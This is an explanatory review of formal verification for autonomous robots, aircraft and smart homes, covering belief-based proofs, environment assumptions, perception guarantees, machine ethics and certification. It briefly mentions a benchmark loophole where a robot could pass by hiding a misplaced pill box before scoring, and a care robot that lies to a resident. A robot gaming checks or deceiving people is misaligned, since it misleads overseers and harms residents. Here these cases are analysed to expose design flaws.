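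The paper presents the gradual release of reasons as a protection for privacy. That makes sense when two separate robots negotiate, but here one robot holds both users' complete data from the start. It protects privacy more usefully by not showing one user's information to the other and by deleting the data when it no longer needs them. Users may also withhold information, but the robot then ignores it, so someone who keeps a health condition private can lose their place.

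### Dignity, consent and privacy

Safety requirements are often easy to state because they concern visible events. *HomeLoop* (2026), a benchmark for simulated home robots, checks each recorded run for conditions such as "the pan never burns" and "the robot never calls the emergency services without need". But the timing of a check still matters. The check on medicine requires only that no wrong pill box be within the resident's reach when the run is scored, so a robot could leave the wrong box beside the resident for an hour, remove it before scoring and pass.

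Because no sensor can detect a loss of dignity, designers have to substitute something observable, such as closing a door or letting a person sleep, and the proof then applies to the substitute rather than to dignity itself. Consent is easier to record, but the record also loses detail. The rehabilitation robot shares a patient's data on request unless the patient "did not grant consent" or the person asking is unauthorised. This rule protects patients only if the software treats those who were never asked as not having consented. It also ignores whether the patient understood the question, or agreed to share exercise results but not medical records.

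The experts De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed disagreed about which principle this rule serves. Two thought it protected autonomy, while another saw it as a legal requirement, and the team adopted that last view. The robot behaves the same either way, but the choice of principle could affect how someone later revises the rule.

Some norms apply to only one person. *A Personalised Formal Verification Framework for Monitoring Activities of Daily Living* (2025) includes a rule for an older adult who, before breakfast, takes salad from the fridge to feed their pets. The formula requires that when this person first opens the fridge in the morning, they have not yet touched any kitchen cupboard or drawer. A violation might be an early sign of a problem, or the salad might have run out. Checking the rule means recording every time the person opens a cupboard. The mealtime rule has a similar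 drawback, since the robot can avoid interrupting a patient's REM sleep only if something monitors the patient's sleep.

These studies measured very little about how people experience such robots. Webster and colleagues used one resident's activities to build their models. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics who had published on SLEEC rules, but no patients or nurses. Reichert and colleagues used fictional users and proposed studies with real ones. Those studies could show whether people still accept their own stated priorities when a robot makes them wait.

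## What does a proof about a machine's beliefs say about the world?

Most of the AJPF properties in the earlier sections refer to what the agent believes. The aircraft, for example, taxies only if it believes it has clearance. Dennis and colleagues chose this form because proving □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, would require a model of everything that could cause harm, including weather, machinery and other people. They instead prove □B ¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. Similarly, they replace ◇good with ◇B good.

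In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster give two reasons for proving claims about a machine's beliefs rather than about the world. First, no model of the real world is perfect, so nobody can say for certain what an action will do. Second, a machine that knowingly creates a danger differs from one that does so because its information was wrong. They call an agent "innocent" if its only fault was an inaccurate belief.

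The formula □B ¬bad means that the agent always believes nothing bad happens. Dennis and colleagues paraphrase it as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is the weaker formula □¬B bad. An agent with no information about danger satisfies only the weaker formula.

### Adding the world back as assumptions

AJPF checks the agent alone, feeding it every combination of beliefs that its sensors could produce. The engineer then writes assumptions about the world as separate logical statements and derives further conclusions from them.

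Dennis and colleagues did this for the robot that searches rubble. On a grid of nine squares, AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. They then added three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square.
- It believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person does not move.

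An automatic theorem prover derived from these assumptions that the robot eventually finds the person. Without the third assumption, the derivation fails, because the person might always be in a different square from the robot. Anyone who knows that the sensor misses people under rubble can see that the first assumption is false.

A satellite agent was a harder test because its programmers had not written it with verification in mind. It had to take the middle position in a line of satellites.

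| Thrusters that may break | Assumptions | What the agent eventually believes | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Requested plans arrive, and carrying them out works | It is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| All three | Planning succeeds | It is holding its position, or a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 79 minutes |
| One | Plans arrive and work, switching fuel lines repairs the thruster, and no break forces the agent to abort | It is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 minutes |

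The result depends heavily on the assumptions in the last row. The proof that the satellite recovers from a broken thruster assumes that the repair succeeds, so AJPF checks only whether the agent responds correctly to each report. The check still revealed cases that simulation and physical tests had missed, such as a thruster that broke again after a repair, and the programmers added plans to handle them.

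### The theorem holds and the person is hit

Suppose that an unmanned aircraft has to land in one of several fields, and that a model checker has proved this property for every field f:

□(A land(f) → ¬B occupied(f))

The agent never lands in a field that it believes is occupied. One day a person in dark clothing is standing in the shade of a hedge. The image classifier misses them, so the agent never comes to believe that the field is occupied. It lands there and hits the person. The formula is true throughout this flight, so the accident does not refute the theorem.

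A better property would require a positive belief:

□(A land(f) → B clear(f))

With this property, a failed camera would no longer count as permission to land. But if the classifier reports "clear" whenever it detects nobody, the person is still hit. To protect the person, engineers would also have to establish □(B clear(f) → clear(f)), which no check of the agent can supply. Even that would show only that the field was clear when the agent chose it. A guarantee about the landing itself needs at least five claims besides the proof about the agent:

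| Claim | In the landing example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct perception | A field reported as clear contains nobody the classifier should detect | Shade hides a person |
| Adequate concepts | "Clear" rules out everything the aircraft should not hit | The classifier has no category for an occupied tent |
| Accurate predictions | A clear field stays clear until the aircraft stops | A child runs out from the trees |
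| Reliable execution | The aircraft touches down in the chosen field | A gust carries it into the next one |
| Timely updates | News of a change reaches the agent while it can still climb away | The agent relies on an image that is ten seconds old |

If each of the five claims fails in at most 1% of landings, at most 5% of landings have any such failure, whether or not the failures are related. The proof about the agent cannot lower that figure. It shows only that the agent's program does not add to the risk by landing in a field without believing it is clear.

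Dennis and colleagues hope to prove theorems that include probabilities. In their example, sensors and actions each work 98% of the time, and the theorem would be that the agent has a 97% chance of never believing it is in a bad state. This is still a claim about the agent's beliefs, so an aircraft that has just hit a person it didn't detect would also satisfy it.

### How much of the world to model

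A broad environment model slows the search and causes false alarms, while a narrow one may leave out real cases. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, measured the difference on a cruise-control agent. The agent receives four yes-or-no facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating.

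The broad model allowed all 16 combinations. The narrow one assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which leaves 10. The property being checked was that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking.

| Environment model | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 4,906 | 32 minutes 17 seconds |
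| Narrow | 1,677 | 8 minutes 22 seconds |

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the agent so that it could no longer overrule the driver. The property failed in the broad model, because a driver who kept accelerating could stop the car from ever braking, but it still held in the narrow model, which contained no such driver. When they ran the agent in a motorway simulation, accelerating in unsafe conditions could cause a crash. The 500-foot separation proof and the grid-world rescue proof depend on narrow environments in the same way.

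It is not always obvious which combinations are safe to leave out. A driver is unlikely to press both pedals, but Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor could report that both were pressed.

### Monitoring the assumptions

To remedy this, Ferrando and colleagues keep checking the assumptions while the car drives. They write the narrow model as a trace expression, which describes the sequences of events that may occur. Software uses this expression to generate both the environment for AJPF and a monitor for the running system. In the simulation, the monitor reported an error when the driver accelerated unsafely.

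The model and the monitor should rest on the same assumptions, but Ferrando and colleagues have not yet proved that the two match. As printed, their formula for generating the model requires exactly one belief from each incompatible pair. This would exclude the case where a driver touches neither pedal, which the monitor accepts. The formula probably contains a notation error, but if the mismatch is real, the monitor would fail to report some cases that AJPF had not checked.

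Somebody has to design a safe response for when the system detects a broken assumption, such as handing control to a person. Luckcuck describes a vehicle that makes a safe stop when its surroundings no longer fit the model, for example because another vehicle is too close. An aircraft that is low on fuel has no equivalent safe stop.

This monitor also has a more basic limit. It observes only the agent's actions and the beliefs that arrive from the sensors, so it can detect an unexpected pattern of beliefs but not a false belief that fits the pattern. In the landing example, the classifier wrongly reports "clear", but the model allows that report, so the monitor raises no alarm. The monitor might have detected the error if it had compared the classifier's report with data from a thermal camera.

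### Combining proofs about decisions, physics and time

Engineers can also prove some of the missing claims with other tools and combine the results. For another version of the cruise control, Dennis and colleagues relied on a proof by Loos and colleagues that cars following certain control rules never collide. Loos and colleagues had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix program steps with differential equations. AJPF then established:

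□(A accelerate → B safe)

If other software calculates "safe" correctly, the agent obeys the rule about when a car may accelerate. But Loos and colleagues' rules also require a moving car to brake within a fixed reaction time whenever the gap is unsafe. An agent that held its speed when the gap was unsafe would satisfy the AJPF formula, even though the collision proof would not cover it. The actual agent has a plan for braking, but this formula does not test it. Ferrando and colleagues' later property concerns braking but sets no deadline.

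*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) used two model checkers to handle deadlines. In a platoon, a person drives the lead vehicle and the others follow automatically. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader, which instructs the vehicle behind the chosen place to open a gap of about 17 metres. The leader then sends its agreement, and the joining vehicle's driver changes lane.

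AJPF cannot express times and is too slow to search a whole platoon, so Kamali and colleagues divided the problem:

- AJPF checked the actual program of one vehicle against arbitrary perceptions and messages. If the vehicle never believes that the leader has agreed, it never starts to change lane. The agent verification took around 12 hours.
- Uppaal, a model checker for timed systems, checked a simplified model of a leader and three followers. A vehicle receives the leader's agreement only after the gap has opened. The Uppaal checks took less than 3 seconds.

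Together, these results mean that no vehicle starts to join until there is room. Kamali and colleagues prove that the results can be combined under three conditions. First, AJPF's environment must allow everything that the timed one allows, which they ensure by weakening "within three seconds" to "eventually". Second, the agents must have no timed behaviour of their own. Third, no requirement may mix time with belief. This last condition excludes the kind of requirement that the landing aircraft needs, such as "within two seconds of a person entering the field, the agent believes it is occupied".

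The timing results also depend on estimates that changing lane takes 15 to 25 seconds, and that adjusting a gap and closing up to the vehicle ahead take 5 to 15 seconds each. Joining involves one lane change and three of the shorter steps, so it should take 30 to 70 seconds. The property that Kamali and colleagues print gives 50 to 90 seconds, so the model presumably used different limits from those in the text.

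They left out the procedures for handling delayed messages because they made the agent too complex for AJPF to verify any property. A real platoon would need those procedures. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later added reasoning about road space. A vehicle first claims space in the target lane and turns the claim into a reservation only when it decides that the move is safe.

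A more general approach gives every component a contract, which states the component's assumptions and what it guarantees if they hold. Dennis's later overview, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*, describes such contracts for a rescue rover. She and her colleagues used them to prove that if every planned route is too long for the battery, the rover eventually plans a route to its charger, if one exists.

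Two gaps remain between that proof and a real rover. The contract for the agent that chooses targets covers every possible position, but AJPF checked the agent only for particular ones. The rules for combining contracts also assume that only the component changes anything before it produces its output, but in a disaster area, people may move while the rover is planning.

### What can be proved about neural perception

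In all these proofs, somebody else has to show that the beliefs are true, which is hard when a neural network produces them. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, attribute the difficulty to the networks' size, their sensitivity to small changes in the surroundings, and their lack of a formal specification. For example, nobody can write down in logic which arrangements of pixels show a person.

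One solution is to measure the network's errors. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical method that needs no model of the camera. Suppose engineers record 99 perception errors and sort them from smallest to largest. If the next error comes from the same conditions, it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th on the list.

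A vehicle makes many observations in one run, which makes the bound harder to use. For 95% confidence over 100 steps, the simplest method requires 99.95% confidence at each step, and therefore at least 1,999 recordings. The resulting bounds are often too loose to prove anything useful. Errors depend on what the vehicle is doing (images may blur at high speed, for example), so Geng and colleagues tighten the bounds by calculating a separate one for each region of the vehicle's possible states. They then compute every position the vehicle could reach if its errors stay within the bounds. They applied this to Mountain Car, a standard control problem, and to a tenth-scale racing car that senses its surroundings with lasers.

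The guarantee would not cover the person by the hedge. It is an average over the recorded conditions, so a network could meet it while almost always failing in some rare situation. It also concerns errors in a measured quantity, such as a car's position in its lane, rather than failures to detect a person. A table of how often the network mistakes each situation for another suits yes-or-no beliefs better. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) cites research that uses such tables for aircraft taxiing by camera.

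The other solution is to replace the camera with a model that generates images, then verify the whole loop of image, network and vehicle. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a compact, trained image generator whose inputs are the vehicle's state and a few physical quantities, such as lighting. Each quantity can vary over a fixed range, so a proof covers every image the generator can produce within those ranges.

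Akinwande and colleagues tested their verification procedure on an emergency-braking problem. With an older image generator, the best previous tool had left 38% of the possible starting states undecided, and their procedure decided all of them. With their own generator and colour images, for which nobody had reported results before, it decided more than 80%. That figure includes states from which the procedure found a failure, so it is not the share proved safe.

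Akinwande and colleagues state that the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the image model is faithful. They trained their model on images from a simulator, so it may differ from the simulator, and the simulator may differ from a real camera. The choice between broad and narrow environments also applies to the image model, since a proof that covers every level of brightness doesn't cover fog unless the model includes fog.

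Retraining the network would invalidate either kind of result. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) criticises the usual practice of separating evidence gathered during development from evidence gathered in operation, because the resulting arguments cannot adapt when a system changes.

### Innocent and negligent machines

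Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend belief-relative proof by comparing the agent to a person. In their view, people behave safely if they consider all the information they have and competently choose the safest option they can see. By that standard, the landing agent did nothing wrong. They treat the accuracy of its beliefs as a separate question that needs its own analysis.

But the law also considers how people came to hold their beliefs. A driver who pulls out without looking may sincerely think the road is clear. A court would probably still find the driver negligent, because a careful driver would have looked.

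Engineers can write part of this standard into the specification, because looking is an action. They could require the agent to fly low over a field before landing there, and to prefer a field it has inspected to one it has not. AJPF could check both rules. An agent that landed without looking would break them, though it might still satisfy the original property about occupied fields.

Other faults come from things the agent doesn't control, such as its camera, its classifier's training images and the confidence level at which the classifier reports a person. If the manufacturer raises that level from 50% to 90% because scarecrows keep causing false alarms, the agent will believe that fewer fields are occupied. Every proof about its choices will still hold, even though people on the ground will be in more danger.

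Comparing the agent to a human pilot is misleading because the agent cannot choose whether to fly with a poor classifier. A pilot who knows that their eyesight is poor is at fault for flying at all, but responsibility for flying with a poor classifier falls on whoever approved its use. "Innocent" therefore fairly describes the decision program, but not the whole aircraft or its manufacturer. The distinction could still help after an accident, because if the recorded beliefs show that the agent believed the field was clear, investigators can concentrate on why it did.

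## Is a machine that provably follows its ethical rules ethically adequate?

An agent whose beliefs are all true can still do the wrong thing if its rules are wrong. Dennis and Fisher describe this happening while they developed a program to run a smart home. If the house caught fire at night, they wanted the program to turn on the lights and get everyone out. But the program followed an ethical principle that did not permit the evacuation.

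### The smart home that would not evacuate

The program used the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology. Roughly, the principle allows a person to accept harm as a side effect of doing good, but not to use harm as the means. For example, a doctor may give a dying patient a painkiller that could shorten the patient's life, but may not kill the patient to end the pain.

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) turned the principle into formulas that software can check. The software library, HERA, uses a small causal model of each decision, which lists the possible actions and consequences, what causes each consequence, and which consequences the agent intends. The model also gives each consequence a utility, a number for how good or bad it is.

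HERA identifies causes with a "but-for" test. One fact causes another if both are true and the second would be false without the first. To apply the test, the program sets the first fact to false and recalculates everything that depends on it. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues later rebuilt HERA inside an agent system called Juno, which AJPF can check (*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, 2021).

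In Dennis and Fisher's simplified example, the house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Four equations describe what follows:

```
lights_on          := turn_lights_on
people_can_see     := lights_on ∨ daylight
people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt ∧ people_can_see
people_are_safe    := people_leave_house ∨ ¬danger_in_house
```

Keeping the lights on has a utility of −1 because it uses resources, and people being safe has a utility of +10. The house intends people to leave when it attempts an evacuation, and it intends the lights to be on when it turns them on.

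The published example leaves some details open, so the results below assume that it is night, that fire means danger, that every unlisted utility is zero, and that a house that does both things has both intentions. An action is permissible only if it meets all five conditions.

| Condition | Turning on the lights and evacuating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The action itself is not bad | Neither action has a utility of its own | Holds |
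| 2. No intended consequence is bad | The house intends the lights to be on, which has utility −1 | Fails |
| 3. Some intended consequence is good | People leaving has utility 0, and safety is not on the list of intentions | Fails |
| 4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one | The lights let people see, so they can leave and be safe | Fails |
| 5. The total utility is positive | 10 − 1 = 9 | Holds |

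Dennis and Fisher discuss only the failure of the fourth condition, which they had not anticipated because they had not fully grasped the principle's conditions. In daylight the house can evacuate without the lights, so no harm is a means to anything and the fourth condition holds. The third condition still fails, because the only intended consequence is that people leave, which has no value of its own in the model. The example as printed therefore forbids evacuation at any time of day.

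The program Dennis and Fisher actually ran may not have had these extra faults. In the 2021 version of Juno, the designers found that users struggled to list the aims of each action, so the software inferred them. It treated a consequence of an action as an aim if that consequence was one of the system's general goals. If the double-effect program worked this way and safety was its only goal, conditions 2 and 3 would hold and only condition 4 would fail.

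The other three options are impermissible too, because they fail condition 5. Turning on the lights alone has a total utility of −1, while evacuating in the dark and doing nothing each total 0. When Juno finds no permissible action, it does nothing by default. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues point out that, apart from this default, Juno is designed to perform only actions that HERA has judged permissible. That guarantee would hold even if Juno did nothing while the house burned with everyone inside.

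### Testing the repair

The four designers of Juno could not agree on how to fix the problem. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards giving the lights a utility of 0 and treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on, with a utility of −1. In this model people can see because the lights are on, not because the house has used electricity, so the harm becomes a side effect.

This change makes conditions 2 and 4 hold, but condition 3 still fails. Someone also has to list safety as an intended consequence of the evacuation, and then all five conditions hold. (Dennis and Fisher's formula for condition 2 requires every intended consequence to be strictly good, which even this version would fail. Their wording and the original HERA formula require only that none be bad, so the formula is probably a misprint.)

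The repair is fragile because the 2024 version of condition 4 is stricter than HERA's. HERA's version forbids a bad consequence that causes a good one, while the 2024 version forbids a bad consequence that causes a good or neutral one. If a modeller added the fact that using electricity raises the meter reading, and gave that rise a utility of 0, the repaired house would again rule out evacuation.

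The same repair could also permit actions that the principle is meant to forbid. In one of HERA's test cases, a care robot tries to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by telling him that it will go to the junkyard if he does not. The lie improves his health (utility +5), but HERA forbids it because his false belief (−1) is the means to that improvement. If a modeller instead set the false belief to 0 and added a further consequence, "Mr Smith has been deceived", at −1, the lie would pass all five conditions.

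The two cases differ because a house that could light its rooms without using any resources would be just as safe, whereas a lie that produced no false belief would not get Mr Smith to exercise. But the formulas do not reflect this difference if the modeller has separated the harm from the fact that causes it, so a person has to judge whether that separation is honest.

Juno's utilities can change with the context, which allows another possible repair. In the 2021 model, leaving the house normally has a small negative utility, which rises to zero if there is a fire. The designers could make the same change for turning on the lights. That would fix the evacuation, but if someone fell on the stairs at night, condition 4 would still forbid the house to turn on the lights so that others could help. Moving the negative utility downstream covers both emergencies.

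### Checking the theory and checking the result

Dennis and Fisher divide the properties they have proved about ethical machines into two kinds. The first is that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, which often means that it always chooses the least unethical option according to that theory. The second is that particular scenarios turn out as people think they should.

The emergency-landing check on the Ethan aircraft agent was a scenario test. Four possible sites give 15 combinations in which at least one is available, and a person can judge the right choice in each without knowing how the program ranks harms.

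The smart home could pass every test of the first kind and still fail the obvious scenario. For Juno, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues wrote that scenario as:

□(B fire → ◇D evacuate)

Here D means that the agent has attempted the action. AJPF proved the property for a utilitarian agent, which chooses the option with the highest total utility, and for a Kantian one, which may not use a person merely as a means. The paper reports no result for double effect. The formula also doesn't guarantee that the action succeeds, so an agent that ordered an evacuation in the dark would satisfy it even if nobody could find the door.

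The Kantian agent also used the utilitarian program, which chose among the options the Kantian principle allowed. The designers added this step because the Kantian principle only rules options out, so on an ordinary evening it gives no reason to prefer turning on the lights to evacuating the house. The proof that this agent evacuates the house in a fire therefore applies to the two programs together.

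A proof of the first kind also gives no reason to prefer one theory to another. Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, describe a house shortly before Christmas with a noisy child and a mother who has presents to wrap. Video games are bad for the child but would keep the child quiet. Three theories give three answers:

| Theory | What the house does | Reason |
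|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Turns on the game | The mother then watches her favourite show, which has a higher utility than wrapping |
| Kantian | Turns on the game and reminds her about the presents | The child benefits from the wrapping |
| Double effect | Nothing | Either alternative uses a harm to achieve a good |

An engineer could prove that each program follows its theory perfectly, and the family would still have to decide which one it wanted.

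### What stakeholders can approve

Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to refute the argument that a machine needs no further verification if its stakeholders, the people it affects, approve its values. Some researchers argue this because the program states those values explicitly, so stakeholders can inspect them, and the system is "correct by construction" once they approve them.

Each part of the model seems reasonable on its own. Electricity costs a little, safety matters far more, and nobody should cause harm as a means to good. A stakeholder could approve all of this and still be horrified by what the house did. The developers also missed the problem, though they knew the system far better than most stakeholders would.

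Approval can show that particular people accepted particular rules and numbers, which matters for the system's legitimacy and for working out who is responsible after an accident. But those people might still reject some of the decisions that follow from the rules.

Stakeholders could review a system's decisions as well as its values. They could easily overlook a utility of −1 for the lights, but anyone would object to "if there is a fire at night, nobody leaves". They could not review every decision, since even ten yes-or-no facts about a house give 1,024 situations. They would have to state general requirements, such as evacuating whenever there is a fire, and use a model checker to find counterexamples.

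### When there is no agreed answer

Many ethical dilemmas have no agreed answer to put in a specification. The best known are the trolley problems, based on cases that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Small changes to the story, such as having to push a person into the trolley's path, greatly change people's judgments. Cave and colleagues see no reason to expect that all philosophers, let alone the public, would accept any single account of ethical behaviour.

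Even people who agree on double effect may disagree about what it permits. HERA's version allows a crew to throw its heaviest member into the sea to stop an overloaded boat from sinking. He would drown anyway if the boat sank, so under the but-for test, throwing him overboard does not cause his death. The program applies the definition correctly, but few people would accept that conclusion. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) formalises several versions of the doctrine, some stricter than others, so a claim that a machine obeys "double effect" is incomplete unless it specifies which version.

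Cave and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that societies often act together despite deep disagreement, using courts, votes, mediation and public consultation to reach compromises that people accept as legitimate. Engineers could write such a compromise into a specification and verify that a machine follows it.

Many failures also involve no moral disagreement. Müller (2020) argues in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that something is a problem for AI ethics only if people do not readily know the right thing to do. By that standard, the burning house is not an ethical problem, since everyone knows the right response is to evacuate. Verification is most useful here, because people can state the correct result with confidence. More verification could also show exactly where two ethical theories disagree, but not which one is right.

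### Machines that are unsure what is right

Designers can try to represent a machine's uncertainty instead of committing it to one answer. Lindner and colleagues suggest that when several ethical principles conflict, a robot could hesitate and ask people what they think is right. This would suit the Christmas presents example better than the fire example, where there may be little time to ask.

HERA can also assign probabilities to different accounts of what people value. In a deliberately absurd example, a robot does not know whether it should bake a cake or kill three people. It considers four possibilities, in which cakes and deaths are each either good or bad, and initially treats them as equally likely. It assumes that people are four times as likely to praise a good thing as a bad one, and four times as likely to punish a bad thing as a good one.

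The robot then sees someone praise a cake and someone punish the killing of three people. Under the utilitarian principle, its confidence that baking is permissible rises from 50% to 80%, and its confidence that the killing is permissible falls from 50% to 20%. The calculation is correct, but a 20% chance that killing three people is permissible is still alarming. The designers could start the robot with a strong belief that killing is bad, but they would then be supplying the moral judgement themselves.

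Another method, hypothetical retrospection, deals with uncertainty about consequences. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues apply it to machines in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023). For each possible outcome of an action, the program checks whether the choice would be defensible in retrospect, given what was known at the time.

Suppose a smoke alarm sounds at 3 a.m. and there is a one in ten chance of a real fire. The house should evacuate the family. If there is no fire, they will be cold and annoyed, but the decision was reasonable. If the house lets everyone sleep and there is a fire, the decision is very hard to defend, because the risk was known and leaving would have been a minor inconvenience.

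The method can use arguments from several ethical theories, and those arguments also explain the choice. Engineers could verify that a program compares them correctly, but people have to decide which arguments count and what to do when good ones conflict. If "never use a harm as a means" counted as a decisive argument, the house might still leave the lights off.

### Missing facts and inflexible rules

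A program can take into account only the considerations in its model. The smart-home example includes no resident who uses a wheelchair and no fire that blocks the front door, and a model checker could examine every state of that model without finding either omission. The care robot's original rules had the same weakness because they ignored the long-term harm of missing medicine.

Miles Brundage argues more broadly in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) that machine ethics cannot guarantee ethical behaviour, partly because the world is so complex and computers have limited capacity. He accepts that it may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations. Dennis and Fisher largely concede his point in a 2018 paper, writing that without an agreed philosophical framework, a system that compares ethical features will probably, at best, choose the right outcome most of the time.

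That aim is reasonable for a system that decides when to remind someone about presents, but less so for one that handles fires. A more useful standard for emergencies might require a few results to always hold and tolerate imperfect choices elsewhere. Verification can help establish that those results hold, if people have identified the right ones and included the relevant facts.

Some critics doubt that rules can capture moral judgement at all. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) notes that ethical guidelines are usually abstract and that their terms depend on context. A programmer has to reduce each term to one fairly clear interpretation and cannot anticipate every other meaning it might have. People also bring common-sense judgements to a guideline, such as the trivial choice between cake and death, but a machine lacks these judgements unless someone programs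 them in.

One reply is to learn the rules from judgements about cases. GenEth, a system developed by Michael and Susan Anderson, learns from the judgements of professional ethicists. It compares two actions by how much each affects features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy, and infers a rule for when one action is preferable. For a care robot with six possible actions and eight ethical features, the resulting rule had 13 separate combinations of conditions.

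The rule is explicit, so people can inspect it and use it to explain a decision. But 13 regions are already hard to check by eye, and a mistake could enter when the system infers the rule or when someone programs it. Formal verification could check the rule for contradictions and test it on new cases, but it could not show that the ethicists judged the original cases well or that a new patient resembled the ones they considered.

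Dennis has raised a related doubt, pointing out that ordinary people function as moral agents while seldom using philosophical theories. She suggests that reasoning about responsibilities might be a better basis for practical machines. A house with a responsibility to get people out of a fire would presumably have turned on the lights, but someone would still have to decide what it should do when two responsibilities conflict.

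### Who sets the values

In the 2021 Juno paper's ethics statement, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues ask whose ethics such a system captures, who is excluded from the consultation, and when the values of society should override those of an individual. They state that their technical methods do not remove these problems. Müller adds that real policy depends on who holds power, as well as on ethical theory. For example, saving electricity might count for more in a smart home if the landlord, rather than the tenants, chose the utility values.

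Verification cannot make that choice fair, but it can limit what the person in control may change. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues expect users to adjust their own systems, for instance when their views on children's screen time change. After each change, the model checker could test every combination of contexts and reject any setting that would prevent the house from being evacuated in a fire. Users could then control ordinary household decisions but could not remove protections that the law requires.

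Dennis and Fisher suggest something similar for machines that learn their users' values. If the machine stored what it learned as explicit rules, it could repeatedly check them against standard scenarios and warn people about any conflict. Somebody would still have to choose the standard scenarios, so the political question would remain, but more people could see it.

### Does the house need ethical reasoning at all?

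An ordinary fire alarm connected to the lights would have served the family better than a program that reasoned about double effect. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argue more generally that the usual reasons for giving machines moral reasoning are unconvincing, and that harm can be prevented by making machines safe, without making them moral.

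Dennis and Fisher reply that designers cannot always work out in advance what would be ethical, because machines increasingly operate in changing and uncertain places. That is a good reason to have some ethical reasoning available, but not to use it for a house fire, which designers can easily foresee. The Ethan aircraft agent's design is more sensible because it uses ethical reasoning only when its ordinary plans have run out. A smart home built that way would follow its fire plan without applying the principle of double effect.

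More verification could help settle this dispute in particular cases. Engineers could test a simple set of safety rules and an ethical reasoner on the same scenarios and compare their failures. If the reasoner did no better in unusual situations and sometimes failed in familiar ones, it would not be worth including.

### False confidence

A proof may also lead people to trust a machine more than they should. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a mathematical proof can apply only to an abstract program, while the behaviour of a physical computer is an empirical matter. Ethical machines have a further gap between the formal rules and the values that people meant them to express. Testing the hardware would not have closed that gap in the smart home, because the computer was doing what the rules required.

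Commercial pressure could make this worse. Müller warns that industry and policymakers sometimes use the label "ethical" mainly for public relations, much as they use "green". The manufacturer of a house that did not evacuate its occupants could truthfully advertise it as formally verified to follow an ethical principle. Further proofs of the same kind would make the advertisement more impressive without improving the house's behavior.

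Defenders of explicit rules reply that such rules make the claim easier to challenge. Dennis and Fisher argued in 2018 that people may tolerate a satnav that chooses a strange route without explanation, but are less likely to accept an unexplained violation of their privacy. With explicit rules, an investigator can trace the failure to evacuate to a value of −1 for the lights and a ban on harmful means. This helps only if the manufacturer lets outsiders see the rules. It would also help if the manufacturer had to publish the scenarios it checked, including what the house does in a fire at night.

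## How do formal proofs count in certifying robots and aircraft?

Certification is the decision, usually made by a regulator, that a system complies with the applicable regulations. Customers can seldom check a manufacturer's claims about a verified machine, but a regulator can demand the evidence before anyone uses it. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) describes certification as a legal rather than a scientific assessment. A certificate means that an aircraft is safe enough under the law, not that it is guaranteed to be safe. For catastrophic failures, this typically means a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no flight-test programme could demonstrate this directly, and certifiers have to combine several kinds of evidence.

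### Certifying the pilot's job

Regulators certify an ordinary aircraft and license its pilot separately. Webster and colleagues noted in 2014 that existing regulations could cover the parts an unmanned aircraft shares with a manned one, but not the work they leave to the pilot on board. The UK's guidelines at the time required an unmanned aircraft to be at least as safe as a manned one, to behave equivalently, and to be "transparent" to other airspace users. Manufacturers wanted definite rules before they invested, while regulators were reluctant to write rules for aircraft not yet in routine use.

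Costello, Jewell and Xu (2020), in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, explain that a US Navy pilot needs more than flying hours and knowledge of procedures to be fully qualified. The commanding officer must also trust the pilot's decisions when something unplanned happens.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) suggests starting with the qualities that people are tested for, or assumed to have, when they are licensed, then working out how to assess software for each.

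| What the pilot contributes | Possible evidence for software |
|---|---|
| Physical skill, such as the fine adjustments needed to land | Simulation and tests of each sub-skill |
| Knowledge of rules and procedures | Scenarios that require the knowledge, or proofs that certain properties always hold |
| A sense of which rules matter most | Proofs about the priorities if the program states them explicitly, and otherwise test scenarios |
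| Common sense that no examiner tests | New requirements that somebody has to write down |

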